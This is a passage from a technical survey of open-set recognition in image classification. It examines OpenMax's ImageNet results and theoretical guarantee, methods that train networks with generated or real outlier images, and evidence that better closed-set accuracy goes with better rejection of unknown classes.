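|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (far from the class mean) | class 1, 95% | unknown, 99% | class 1, 95% |
| 0.05 (close to the class mean) | class 1, 95% | class 1, 98% | unknown, 99% |

An OpenMax detector implemented from the paper alone may reject typical images and accept strange ones, so a poor OpenMax result in a later comparison is worth checking against the code behind it. The way the Weibull is fitted may also change the results. The notes to the released code warn that the group's own fitting library gives slightly different results from MATLAB's standard function. According to PyPI's *libMR*, the library's download page, the tricky part is keeping track of how the data have been shifted and flipped.

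### The ImageNet test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network for image classification that labels 57.1% of ImageNet validation images correctly. They used 80,000 test images of three kinds:

- 50,000 validation images from the 1,000 known classes of the 2012 ImageNet competition.
- 15,000 images from about 360 classes that were in the 2010 competition but not in the 2012 one. These are the unknown classes.
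- 15,000 "fooling" images, which other researchers had generated by computer so that a network would assign them to a class with near certainty. To a person they look like nothing in that class.

OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points over the whole test set. It handled 9,847 more correctly than the plain network, which cannot reject anything, a gain of 12.3 points. Bendale and Boult also trained the 1-vs-set machine, the older slab method, on the same network's logits. Its F-measure was 0.407, compared with 0.595 for OpenMax. The F-measure ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong labels and wrongly accepted images.

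The 12.3-point gain is less impressive than it sounds because the plain network, by design, gets all 30,000 unknown and fooling images wrong. If it labels 57.1% of the known images correctly, it is right on about 36% of the full test set, while a system that rejected every image would be right on 37.5%. On the same assumption, softmax with a threshold is right on about 44% and OpenMax on about 48%. Thresholded softmax is the fair comparison, and OpenMax's gain over it is real but modest.

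The 4.3-point gain combines OpenMax's advantage on fooling images, which are built to exploit softmax, with a smaller advantage on new classes. Fooling images make up half of the images that OpenMax should reject, and Bendale and Boult acknowledge in their supplement that it rejects them much better than it rejects unknown classes. Their illustrations show the same pattern. Softmax gave one fooling image a probability of 1.0 for "baseball", and OpenMax reduced it to zero. A photograph of rocks, from a real unknown class, had a softmax probability of only 0.15 for "baseball", so a plain threshold could have rejected it.

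Bendale and Boult propose choosing the tail size, α and ε by trying combinations on training images and a sample of images from unknown classes, so OpenMax does rely on some examples of what it should reject. They tried tail sizes from 10 to 50. A larger tail includes more ordinary members of a class, which makes OpenMax reject more images of every kind. It rejected more fooling and unknown images as the tail grew, but beyond 20 it also rejected so many known images that the overall score fell. Revising the logits of fewer than ten classes also made the results worse, while revising more than ten made almost no difference, probably because the logits of lower-ranked classes are too small to matter.

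Some users could not get OpenMax to work. In the GitHub discussion, singhharmeet reported a probability of around 90% for a fooling image that OpenMax should have rejected. Another user trained a network on MNIST digits and found that softmax and OpenMax gave the same predictions, even for random images. Both had built parts of the setup themselves, so their reports are weak evidence against the method, but they suggest that its results are hard to reproduce.

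### What the theorem guarantees

Bendale and Boult prove that a threshold on OpenMax's unknown probability limits open space risk. Their proof treats OpenMax as a weighted sum of functions that fall with distance and applies their earlier theorem about such sums. They state the result for activation space only.

This restriction matters because AlexNet reduces more than 150,000 pixel values to 1,000 logits, so very different images can have nearly the same activation vector. OpenMax accepts any image whose activation vector is close enough to the mean of its top class. The theorem puts no limit on how far such an image can be from the training images in pixel space.

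Bendale and Boult argue that OpenMax still makes deception harder, because to pass as a hammerhead, an image needs a high hammerhead logit and the right relative scores for the other 999 classes. They show one adversarial example, a photograph of a hammerhead with nearly invisible changes that make the network label it "scuba diver". OpenMax classifies the image as unknown with a probability of 0.49. After the image is slightly blurred, OpenMax recognises the hammerhead with a probability of 0.79. They did not test adversarial images systematically, because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. If the changes made the network label the hammerhead a great white shark, they expect OpenMax would not detect the error.

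The proof also repeats the error in the printed formula, stating that 1 − ω falls with distance. Step 5 builds the pseudo-activation for "unknown" from 1 − ω, so that activation would fall too, making distant inputs less likely to count as unknown. Using the multiplier from the code fixes this, because ω itself then falls with distance.

The other problem remains even with the correct multiplier. The earlier theorem requires every weight in the sum to be nonnegative, but OpenMax uses the activations as weights, and logits can be negative. Suppose an input has activations (5, −20, −20) and lies so far from every class mean that its Weibull values are 1. With two revised classes, class 1 drops from 5 to 0 and class 2 rises from −20 to −10. "Unknown" receives 5 from class 1 and −10 from class 2, for a total of −5. Class 1 now has the highest revised activation, and its probability is about 99%.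 Moving the input further out, to (5, −200, −200), raises that probability further. The accepted region is therefore unbounded in this direction.

The guarantee holds if the revised activations are all positive. For an input far from every class mean, OpenMax then moves the entire top logit to "unknown", which outscores every known class. With a thousand classes, the ten largest logits of a photograph will usually be positive, so this gap in the guarantee may rarely matter for AlexNet. It matters more for a network with few classes, where the runners-up often have negative logits.

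### Near relatives of known classes

The guarantee also does not cover unknown inputs that land close to a class mean. Close variants of known classes tend to land there, so Bendale and Boult do not expect OpenMax to reject them. For example, the mean activation vector for "hammerhead" has high logits for other sharks and for large fish. A shark species absent from the training data will produce much the same pattern, so its distance from the mean is small and OpenMax moves hardly any activation to "unknown".

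The OpenMax paper includes a failure that illustrates this. The 2010 competition had classes for both subway trains and streetcars, but the 2012 competition dropped subway trains. Given a photograph of a subway train, softmax labelled it a streetcar with probability 0.52, and OpenMax made the same mistake with probability 0.64.

OpenMax can also reject images of known classes that the network had classified correctly. Softmax correctly identified a photograph of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, with a probability of 0.9991, but OpenMax classified it as unknown. Bendale and Boult observed that OpenMax also often rejects ImageNet images that the network had misclassified, especially those with several objects, such as an image labelled as a lizard that also contained a jeep. Rejecting such an image avoids a wrong answer, but it detects a likely mistake rather than a new class.

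A better distance measure or a better-fitting curve could fix some of these errors. But OpenMax works only from an existing network's logits, so it cannot reject a new moth species that produces the same logits as a known one.

Bendale and Boult noticed that some images from unknown classes had activation vectors close to a class mean but low overall activation, either because the class was closely related to a known one or because the object was small in the picture. Low activation can therefore help identify an unknown class even when the activation pattern resembles a known one, so they kept the confidence threshold in step 7. The maximum logit score measures overall activation more directly, without class means or a Weibull fit.

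## Methods that train a network for unknown classes

OpenMax leaves the trained classifier as it is. Between 2017 and 2021 many researchers changed the training instead, hoping the network would respond differently to classes absent from the training data. According to Sun and Dong, the problem these researchers wanted to fix is that the features of known classes take up space that should be left for unknown ones. Ordinary training does nothing to keep that space empty, because every training image belongs to a known class.

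Training images of the unknown classes are unavailable, so some methods use substitutes, which they generate or take from other datasets. Others use only the known classes but train the network to do more than predict the correct label.

### Generated unknowns

*Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (Ge, Demyanov and colleagues, 2017) introduces G-OpenMax, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make substitutes for examples of unknown classes. A GAN trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. In G-OpenMax, the generator also receives a code for the class of image to produce.

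1. Train an ordinary classifier and the GAN on the K known classes.
2. Give the generator mixed class codes, such as (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), so that it draws something between several classes.
3. Run the generated images through the classifier. Treat the class with the largest weight in the code as the right answer, and keep only the images that the classifier gets wrong.
4. Train a new classifier with K + 1 classes, using the kept images as the extra class, and apply OpenMax to its logits.

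The method assumes that unknown classes resemble mixtures of known ones. Ge and colleagues accept this limit because a system trained on letters is more likely to encounter other letters than colour photographs. The filter in step 3 can also let through pictures of known classes. If the code (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) produces a good picture of the second class, the classifier will assign it to that class, and the method will label it "unknown".

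Ge and colleagues tested G-OpenMax only on handwritten digits and symbols. It beat OpenMax on both, though poor generated images limited its performance on the more varied symbols. Yoshihashi, Shao and colleagues (2018) say in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* that G-OpenMax does not work on natural images because they are too hard to generate.

The method that Neal and colleagues proposed, OSRCI, looks for images just outside the known classes. An encoder E compresses a real training image x into a code, and a generator G turns codes back into images. Starting from E(x), OSRCI searches for a code h that minimises

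‖h − E(x)‖² + log(1 + Σ_k exp(C_k(G(h))))

where C_k is a classifier's logit for known class k. The first term keeps the new image close to the real one. The second approaches zero only when every known class has a strongly negative logit. Applied to a moth photograph, the search might keep the background and the pose while losing the wing pattern that identifies the species. OSRCI then trains a classifier with these images as one additional class.

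### Real outlier images

Borrowing real images avoids the trouble of generating them. Dhamija and colleagues, who introduced the OSCR curve, also proposed two losses for training on negatives. A known image gets the usual loss, −log p_y, where y is its true class. A negative image gets

−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

which is smallest when all K classes have the same probability. Equal probabilities do not require small logits, because softmax ignores their overall level. The second loss, called objectosphere, therefore adds a penalty on the length of the feature vector. It pushes that length towards zero for negatives and above a set minimum for known images.

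Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich developed for OOD detection, likewise trains the network to give uniform probabilities on a large set of outlier images. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested it in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, using 300,000 outliers from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset and excluding any from the CIFAR classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and scored by maximum logit, Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC against six OOD datasets from 94.4% to 98.6%.

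They also ran four of the standard OSR benchmarks and repeated the experiment with YFCC15M, a set of 15 million web photographs, as the outliers. The table gives AUROC with the maximum logit score.

| Training | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5% | 95.6% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Outlier Exposure with tiny images | 96.3% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 80.2% |
| Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M | 90.4% | 93.5% | 89.3% | 81.4% |

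With the tiny images as outliers, Outlier Exposure helped a great deal on the three CIFAR benchmarks but not at all on TinyImageNet. The tiny images had an advantage on CIFAR because the CIFAR images originally came from the same collection. With YFCC15M, the method was worse at detecting new object classes on the CIFAR benchmarks than training with no outliers. But it was better at detecting unfamiliar datasets, raising the average against the six OOD datasets to 97.6%.

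The benefit mostly disappeared at ImageNet scale. Wang and colleagues used the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as known and other ImageNet classes as unknown. Outliers from Places, a collection of scene photographs, raised the AUROC from 80.3% to 82.4% on the easier unknown classes and from 75.1% to 75.6% on the harder ones. Outliers from YFCC15M lowered both scores. In tests on bird species, car models and aircraft, ordinary training did best in every comparison, and outliers from Places lowered the AUROC on the easier bird species from 88.3% to 79.2%.

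Wang and colleagues measured how far the test outliers lay from the training outliers in feature space. Detection got worse as that distance grew, on both small and large datasets. The pattern did not hold when they fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. They suggest this is because CLIP had already trained on YFCC15M, the source of the training outliers, so treating its photographs as outliers damaged what CLIP had learned.

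Vaze and colleagues compared published results for Outlier Exposure with their own plain classifier, which used the maximum logit, for networks trained on CIFAR-100. Against random noise, Outlier Exposure reached 95.7% and the plain classifier 73.5%. Against CIFAR-10, whose images look much like the training images, the plain classifier was slightly ahead, by 77.7% to 75.7%. That small gap means little because the results come from different networks, but Outlier Exposure's large advantage on noise clearly did not carry over to new classes.

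Training on photographs of moths from a neighbouring region as outliers may well help an ecologist's classifier spot new kinds of moth. If the ecologist has only street scenes to use as outliers, training on them could make the classifier worse at this.

### Reconstruction

A classifier can discard details it doesn't need to tell the known classes apart. CROSR, a method by Yoshihashi and colleagues, makes the network keep more of these details by also training it to reconstruct the image. The network produces logits and short codes taken from several of its layers, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the codes. Training minimises the sum of the classification error and the reconstruction error.

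CROSR does not need the decoder at test time. It joins the logits and the codes into one long vector, measures the distance from that vector to the class mean, and fits a Weibull distribution as OpenMax does. A new moth with familiar logits can still have unfamiliar codes. (Both this paper and the G-OpenMax paper repeat the error in OpenMax's printed formula, so they do not settle which version the experiments used.)

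One test used CIFAR-10 for the known classes and cropped ImageNet pictures for the unknown inputs. OpenMax on a plain network had an F-measure of 0.660, and CROSR had 0.721. Adding reconstruction to the training but still measuring distance on the logits alone gave 0.655, so the improvement came from including the codes in the distance.

The codes mattered much less on DenseNet, a stronger network, where OpenMax scored 0.729 after training with reconstruction and CROSR scored 0.733. An ordinary DenseNet with a softmax threshold scored 0.693, which was better than OpenMax on the weaker network.

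In *C2AE*, Oza and Patel (2019) use the reconstruction error as the score. They first train an encoder and a classifier as usual, then freeze both and train a decoder that receives the encoder's features and a class label. The decoder's target is the original image if the label is right and an image from a different class if it is wrong, so the decoder learns to reconstruct the original badly when given a wrong label.

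At test time the decoder tries every known label, and the system keeps the smallest error. With three known classes, a known image might give errors of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, because one label fits. An unknown image might give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, because no label fits. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the first image and reject the second. The amount of computation grows with the number of classes, since a thousand classes require a thousand reconstructions of every image.

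To set the threshold, Oza and Patel fit generalized Pareto distributions to the largest reconstruction errors when the decoder is given the right label and the smallest when it is given a wrong one. These distributions have better theoretical support than the Weibull used in OpenMax. Oza and Patel choose the threshold that minimises the expected error for an assumed share of unknown inputs. In a test on faces, with 12 known people and up to 5,705 unknown ones, this method did better than setting a threshold directly from the raw reconstruction errors. Training the decoder on wrong labels also helped, especially when there were many unknown people.

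C2AE scored 89.5% on CIFAR10, almost 20 points above OSRCI. Its encoder is trained as an ordinary classifier and frozen before the decoder's training begins. The encoder's features and the image therefore contained the information that separated known from unknown images, even though the encoder was not trained for unknown classes.

### Density estimation

A more direct approach is to estimate how common each kind of feature vector is among known images and reject the rare ones. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (2020) introduced OpenHybrid, which does this with a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible network f that maps feature vectors onto a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. The density of a feature vector v is then

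log p(v) = log p_0(f(v)) + log |det(∂f/∂v)|

where p_0 is the density of the simple distribution. The second term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around v. OpenHybrid trains the encoder, the classifier and the flow together, and uses log p(v) as its score.

Accepting an input as known only where the density of its features exceeds a threshold comes close to what Scheirer and colleagues asked for in 2013, which was to limit how much of the space a classifier labels as known. A probability density integrates to one, so the region where it exceeds a threshold t has a volume of at most 1/t. This bound applies only in feature space, where a low density does not necessarily mean a new class. Modelling features still makes sense, because density models of raw images can assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images.

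OpenHybrid's published results are 95.0% on CIFAR10 and 79.3% on TinyImageNet. When Vaze and colleagues trained it under their own settings, it scored well below those results. They suspect that shorter training caused the gap, since the original ran for 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and theirs for 600.

### Reciprocal points

Adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL), by Chen and colleagues, gives each known class k a learned point in feature space that stands for everything *other* than that class. The further an image's features lie from this reciprocal point, the more probable class k becomes:

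p_k = exp(d_k) / Σ_j exp(d_j)

Here d_k combines the Euclidean and cosine distances from the features to the reciprocal point of class k. The rejection score is the largest d_k. An image with distances (9, 2, 3) belongs to class 1 and has a score of 9, whereas an unknown image might have distances (3, 2, 3) and a score of 3. The method assumes that unknown images stay fairly close to all the reciprocal points because they are unlike every known class.

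The distances serve as logits in this formula, so the score resembles the maximum logit. Wang and colleagues treat the reciprocal points as a linear classification layer and apply the maximum logit score directly to ARPL networks.

A second version, ARPL+CS, adds "confusing samples", which a generator produces as stand-ins for unknown classes. Training pushes these samples to be equally far from all the reciprocal points. With the small network that most OSR papers use, adding them raised the AUROC from 90.1% to 91.0% on CIFAR10 and from 76.2% to 78.2% on TinyImageNet.

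Training with the samples is slow. In experiments by Vaze and colleagues, one TinyImageNet split took 7.5 hours with ARPL+CS and 2.5 hours with ordinary training. On larger photographs of birds, cars and aircraft, ARPL+CS took a week on four large graphics processors and performed slightly worse than ARPL without the samples.

### The published scores

Vaze and colleagues collected the AUROCs that these methods had reported by 2021:

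| Method | CIFAR10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| OpenMax | 69.5% | 57.6% |
| G-OpenMax | 67.5% | 58.0% |
| OSRCI | 69.9% | 58.6% |
| CROSR | not reported | 58.9% |
| C2AE | 89.5% | 74.8% |
| OpenHybrid | 95.0% | 79.3% |
| ARPL | 90.1% | 76.2% |
| ARPL+CS | 91.0% | 78.2% |

OpenMax gained 1.8 points over the softmax threshold on CIFAR10, less than the typical variation between class splits, and lost 0.1 on TinyImageNet. Its average gain over all six standard benchmarks was 0.3 points. G-OpenMax and OSRCI, which train on generated unknowns, gained little more, and Yoshihashi and colleagues acknowledge that CROSR's lead over them is within the error bars.

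The scores are much higher from C2AE onwards, but this is weaker evidence for training with unknown classes in mind than it appears. The softmax figures all come from the 2018 experiments of Neal and colleagues, whose networks trained for only 30 epochs. Later papers copied these figures instead of training a new baseline. Oza and Patel, for example, took every figure in their comparison except their own from those experiments.

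The choice of network also matters. RPL, the predecessor of ARPL, scored 70.2% on TinyImageNet with the usual small network and 80.9% with a larger one. This 10.7-point gain is larger than the 8.0-point gain from replacing RPL with ARPL+CS on the small network. Many of these papers did not report accuracy on the known classes, so readers could not tell how much of an improvement came from the new rejection method and how much from a better classifier.

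## The correlation between classification accuracy and rejection

Vaze and colleagues (ICLR 2022) measured accuracy and AUROC on the same networks and found that more accurate networks mostly had a higher AUROC. This was not obvious in advance, because a network that fits its known classes very closely might learn features that are useful for nothing else, and so get worse at noticing new classes.

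### The link on small benchmarks

Vaze and colleagues first trained VGG32, the small network that most OSR papers use, as a plain classifier with an MSP score, with ARPL, and with ARPL+CS. They used the training settings that Chen and colleagues had published for ARPL. They tested each method on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR10, CIFAR+50 and TinyImageNet, with five class splits for each. After averaging over the splits, they reported a Pearson correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC across the 15 pairs of method and dataset. The trend held when they added OSRCI.

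This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it pools benchmarks of very different difficulty. MNIST digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unfamiliar digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. The pooled points would trend upwards even if accuracy had no effect on rejection within any single benchmark.

Within one benchmark, large differences in accuracy can come with small differences in AUROC. On TinyImageNet, the plain classifier's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across the five splits, while its AUROC had a standard deviation of only 1.4. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, each extra point of accuracy would have come with less than 0.3 points of AUROC. The comparison is confounded, though, because each split changes the unknown classes as well as the known ones.

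A single training run avoids that problem because the classes stay fixed. Vaze and colleagues trained a version of VGG32 on CIFAR10 and recorded both measures along the way:

| Epoch | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| 200 | 95.4% | 91.3% |

They also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small. With settings of 0, 0.0001 and 0.001, accuracy was 95.0%, 96.0% and 94.6%, and AUROC was 89.1%, 89.5% and 87.7%, so the two measures ranked the settings in the same order. At 0.01 the network barely learned anything, and accuracy fell to 29.8% and AUROC to 49.8%, which is chance level.

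The trend is less clear at very high accuracy. Vaze and colleagues suggest that AUROC may be too close to its ceiling to show a pattern, or that the relationship really weakens. Later results from Wang and colleagues show that other factors can matter a lot at that point. Their networks had nearly the same accuracy on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 (96.6% and 96.8%), but AUROC with the maximum logit was almost four points lower on CIFAR+50, probably mostly because the unknown classes were different.

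### The link on ImageNet

Vaze and colleagues then tested ready-made ImageNet classifiers from several families, including VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet and MLP-Mixer. All classify the same 1,000 known classes. The researchers drew two sets of 1,000 unknown classes from elsewhere in ImageNet, a "hard" set close in meaning to the known classes and an "easy" set further away.

The correlation was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. A linear fit on accuracy therefore explains about 77% of the variation in AUROC for the hard classes and 40% for the easy ones. Vaze and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to the large differences between architectures. One vision transformer rejected unknown classes better than expected from its accuracy, but its earlier training had included some of those classes. The correlation was stronger for the hard classes, which matter more to the ecologist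 because a new moth species resembles the known ones.

Within the ResNet family, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 1.00 for the easy classes and 0.99 for the hard ones. These figures come from only five models, ResNet-18, 34, 50, 101 and 152, each numbered by its layers. If the models were a random sample, a correlation of 0.99 from five points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.85 to just under 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the five networks differ mainly in depth, so anything else that improves steadily with depth would correlate with AUROC about as well as accuracy does.

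A much larger test gives a more moderate figure. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, evaluated 525 public ImageNet classifiers. For each classifier, they ranked thousands of classes outside its training set by the average confidence it gave to their images. They then formed groups of 1,000 classes at 11 levels of difficulty, from those the classifier rejected most easily to those it most often mistook for known classes.

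Accuracy predicted rejection better than any other factor they examined. The Spearman correlation (which compares rankings rather than raw values) between accuracy and average AUROC was 0.65. Among the most accurate fifth of the models, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the difficulty level. Part of this drop is expected, because a narrower range of accuracies tends to lower any correlation. But among the same top models, the classifier's ability to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones became more informative. Its correlation with rejection rose from 0.4–0.5 among all models to 0.54–0.77. If you are choosing between two very accurate classifiers, this ability may be a better guide than a small difference in accuracy.

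Some new classes were hard for every model to reject. The viceroy butterfly closely resembles the monarch, which is a known class, and every classifier that Galil and colleagues studied labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs.

### Raising accuracy on TinyImageNet

A correlation across existing models cannot show the effect of improving a particular classifier. Vaze and colleagues tested this effect by adding common training techniques to a plain VGG32 classifier on TinyImageNet, the hardest of the standard benchmarks.

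Vaze and colleagues first retested the plain-threshold baseline. OSR papers had copied its AUROC of 57.7% from Neal and colleagues, who trained their networks for 30 epochs. With 100 epochs and the same kind of network and score, Vaze and colleagues got 68.9%. They attribute the gap to training length, but their results include no 30-epoch run, so other differences in the setup may have contributed. The baseline at 100 epochs was about 10 points above the published scores for OpenMax, G-OpenMax, OSRCI and CROSR.

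The table shows how each further change affected the results. Every figure is an average over five class splits, and each row includes the changes from the rows above unless it replaces them. Vaze and colleagues give the full breakdown in the published version.

| Training and score | Accuracy | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random crops, MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% | 51.4% |
| Maximum logit instead of MSP | 64.3% | 69.6% | 50.7% |
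| 200 epochs, cosine schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% | 64.3% |
| CutOut instead of random crops | 77.6% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| RandAugment instead of CutOut | 79.8% | 76.6% | 67.3% |
| 600 epochs, two restarts | 82.5% | 78.2% | 70.3% |
| Warmup | 82.5% | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% | 74.3% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 84.0% | 76.1% |

Switching from MSP to the maximum logit left the networks unchanged, so accuracy stayed the same. AUROC, which measures how well the score separates known images from unknown ones, rose by 0.7 points, but OSCR, which also takes into account whether known images are labelled correctly, fell by the same amount.

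The biggest jump in accuracy came from doubling the training time and replacing a learning rate schedule that dropped in sudden steps with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Together the two changes added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC, but the table does not show how much each contributed.

The next two rows show the effect of changing the data augmentation, which randomly alters each training image every time it is used. CutOut, which hides a patch of the image, made little difference. RandAugment, which applies a random mix of distortions such as rotations and colour changes, added 2.2 points of accuracy and 1.2 of AUROC over CutOut. Training for 600 epochs and resetting the learning rate to its starting value twice added another 2.7 points of accuracy and 1.6 of AUROC.

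Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 20 epochs, had almost no effect. Label smoothing then added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 points of AUROC. In the last row, averaging five networks, each trained on a different random resample of the training data, added about one point to each measure.

Overall, accuracy rose by 21 points and AUROC by 15.1. Vaze and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the two. Differences in difficulty could explain the 0.95 correlation across benchmarks, but they cannot explain this one, because every row uses the same class splits.

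### Label smoothing and the question of cause

Label smoothing is an exception to the pattern because it raises AUROC by more than its gain in accuracy would predict. From the second row of the table to the warmup row, accuracy rises by 18.2 points and AUROC by 8.8, or about half a point of AUROC for each point of accuracy. At that rate, the 1.7 points of accuracy from label smoothing would add about 0.8 points of AUROC, but AUROC rose by 4.6. The extra 3.8 points are a quarter of the total AUROC improvement in the table.

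The technique changes the target that the network learns to match. Ordinary training uses a target probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With K classes and a smoothing value s, the targets become

- 1 − s + s/K for the correct class, and
- s/K for each of the others.

A common choice for the label-smoothing parameter s is 0.1, but Vaze and colleagues used an extreme value, 0.9, for TinyImageNet. With 20 known classes, the standard formula then gives a target of 0.145 for the correct class and 0.045 for each of the others. A softmax network matches these targets exactly when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln(0.145/0.045), or about 1.17. Without smoothing, no finite gap minimizes the training loss, which keeps falling as the gap grows.

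Label smoothing acts directly on the logits, which the rejection score also measures. It could therefore improve the AUROC by changing how the logits of known and unknown images are distributed, even if it doesn't improve classification accuracy. Label smoothing has since become a research topic in OSR. *SmoothOperator* (2026) proposes a modulated form of it for known and unknown classes that look very similar.

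This makes it harder to say that accuracy itself causes better rejection. None of the changes in the table raises accuracy directly. Each one alters the training, which alters the features and logits that both accuracy and AUROC depend on. Accuracy may well be a sign of good features rather than the cause of good rejection. We can't draw a conclusion either way from the smaller differences in the table, because Vaze and colleagues trained one network per split with a fixed random seed, and a difference of half a point between two training methods could easily be noise.

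Accuracy still worked well as a guide. Vaze and colleagues chose the label smoothing and RandAugment settings by testing accuracy only on held-out images of known classes, and the AUROC also improved. The ecologist, who has no photographs of undiscovered moths, could do the same with photographs of known ones.

The best label smoothing value was zero on every standard benchmark except TinyImageNet, where the plain classifier's record depends on smoothing. Without it, the classifier's AUROC was 78.4%, about the same as the published 78.2% for ARPL+CS and below OpenHybrid's 79.3%.

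### Retraining the purpose-built methods

Vaze and colleagues then applied the improved training to all six standard benchmarks, leaving out the ensemble to keep the comparison fair. They also retrained OSRCI and ARPL+CS with similar improvements. All networks in the table are versions of VGG32, and the figures are AUROCs in per cent.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet | Average |
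|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MSP, as published in 2018 | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| Plain, MSP, retrained | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| Plain, MLS, retrained | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 94.6 |
| OSRCI, as published | 98.8 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| OSRCI, retrained | 98.5 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
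| OpenHybrid, as published | 99.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 79.3 | 93.4 |
| ARPL+CS, as published | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 | 93.0 |
| ARPL+CS, retrained | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 | 94.5 |

In the published figures, ARPL+CS led the plain classifier by 14 points on average. Giving both methods the improved training cut the lead to 1.7 points, with the plain classifier still using MSP. Replacing MSP with the maximum logit put the plain classifier 0.03 points ahead.

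The plain classifier and ARPL+CS also score close to each other on each benchmark, so their similar averages are not the result of large differences cancelling out. The plain classifier is ahead on MNIST, SVHN and TinyImageNet, and ARPL+CS is ahead on the three CIFAR benchmarks. No gap is larger than 0.5 points, which is within the usual variation between class splits.

The plain classifier also beat OpenHybrid's published results on four of the six benchmarks, though not on MNIST or CIFAR10. This comparison is less controlled because OpenHybrid trained for much longer.

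Retraining raised OSRCI's AUROC by 17.3 points on CIFAR10 but by only 4.0 on TinyImageNet, where it ended more than 20 points behind the plain classifier. OSRCI had beaten the plain threshold on every benchmark in 2018, but after retraining it lost to the plain classifier on all of them. Its generated images may have held it back, because Vaze and colleagues improved only the training of its final classifier, not the image generator.

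ARPL seems to help when training is short and simple, but not when training is long and well tuned. In the first row of their TinyImageNet experiment, Vaze and colleagues trained a plain classifier with ARPL's settings, and it scored 68.9%, compared with the published score of 76.2% for ARPL.

The plain classifier also did well on a harder test with 100 known bird species. Its AUROC was 88.3% for the unknown species least similar to the known ones and 76.3% for the most similar. ARPL, also with improved training, scored 83.5% and 72.1%.

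Vaze and colleagues conclude that the difference between a well-trained plain classifier and the best OSR methods is negligible. One preprint version of the paper is titled "A Good Closed-Set Classifier is All You Need", and the published version adds a question mark. The question mark is appropriate because the experiments show only that two leading methods add little or nothing to a well-trained classifier on these benchmarks. A future method may still add more, and an AUROC of 83% on TinyImageNet leaves plenty of room for improvement.

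*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) uses the correlation to explain poor rejection. In this study, a network learns three types of epileptic seizure from brain recordings and has to reject others. Its accuracy was between 55% and 74%, depending on which type the researchers held out, and the paper argues that this limits any rejection score computed from the network. Accuracy is unlikely to be the only limit, because MSP had an AUROC of 55.1% while the energy score, which combines all the logits and keeps their overall level, reached 64.2% on the same networks.

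### The same pattern in OOD detection

Vaze and colleagues found a similar link in OOD detection. They trained four ResNets on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 images as the unfamiliar inputs. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.97, but with only four models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to nearly 1, so the data are also compatible with a weak link. The four networks also had similar accuracies, all around 70%.

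Earlier the same year, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied the same pair of datasets with much stronger networks. They took models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and trained them further on CIFAR-100. They scored inputs by MSP and by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary.

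| Model | Accuracy | AUROC with MSP | AUROC with Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet (BiT) | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| Larger ResNet (BiT) | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Vision transformer, stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

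Accuracy and detection rose together within the same type of model. The larger ResNet did better on both than the smaller one, and the fully trained vision transformer did better on both than the one whose training was stopped early. But accuracy was a poor guide to detection when comparing different types of model. The larger ResNet was slightly more accurate than the vision transformer, yet its AUROC with MSP was 8 points lower.

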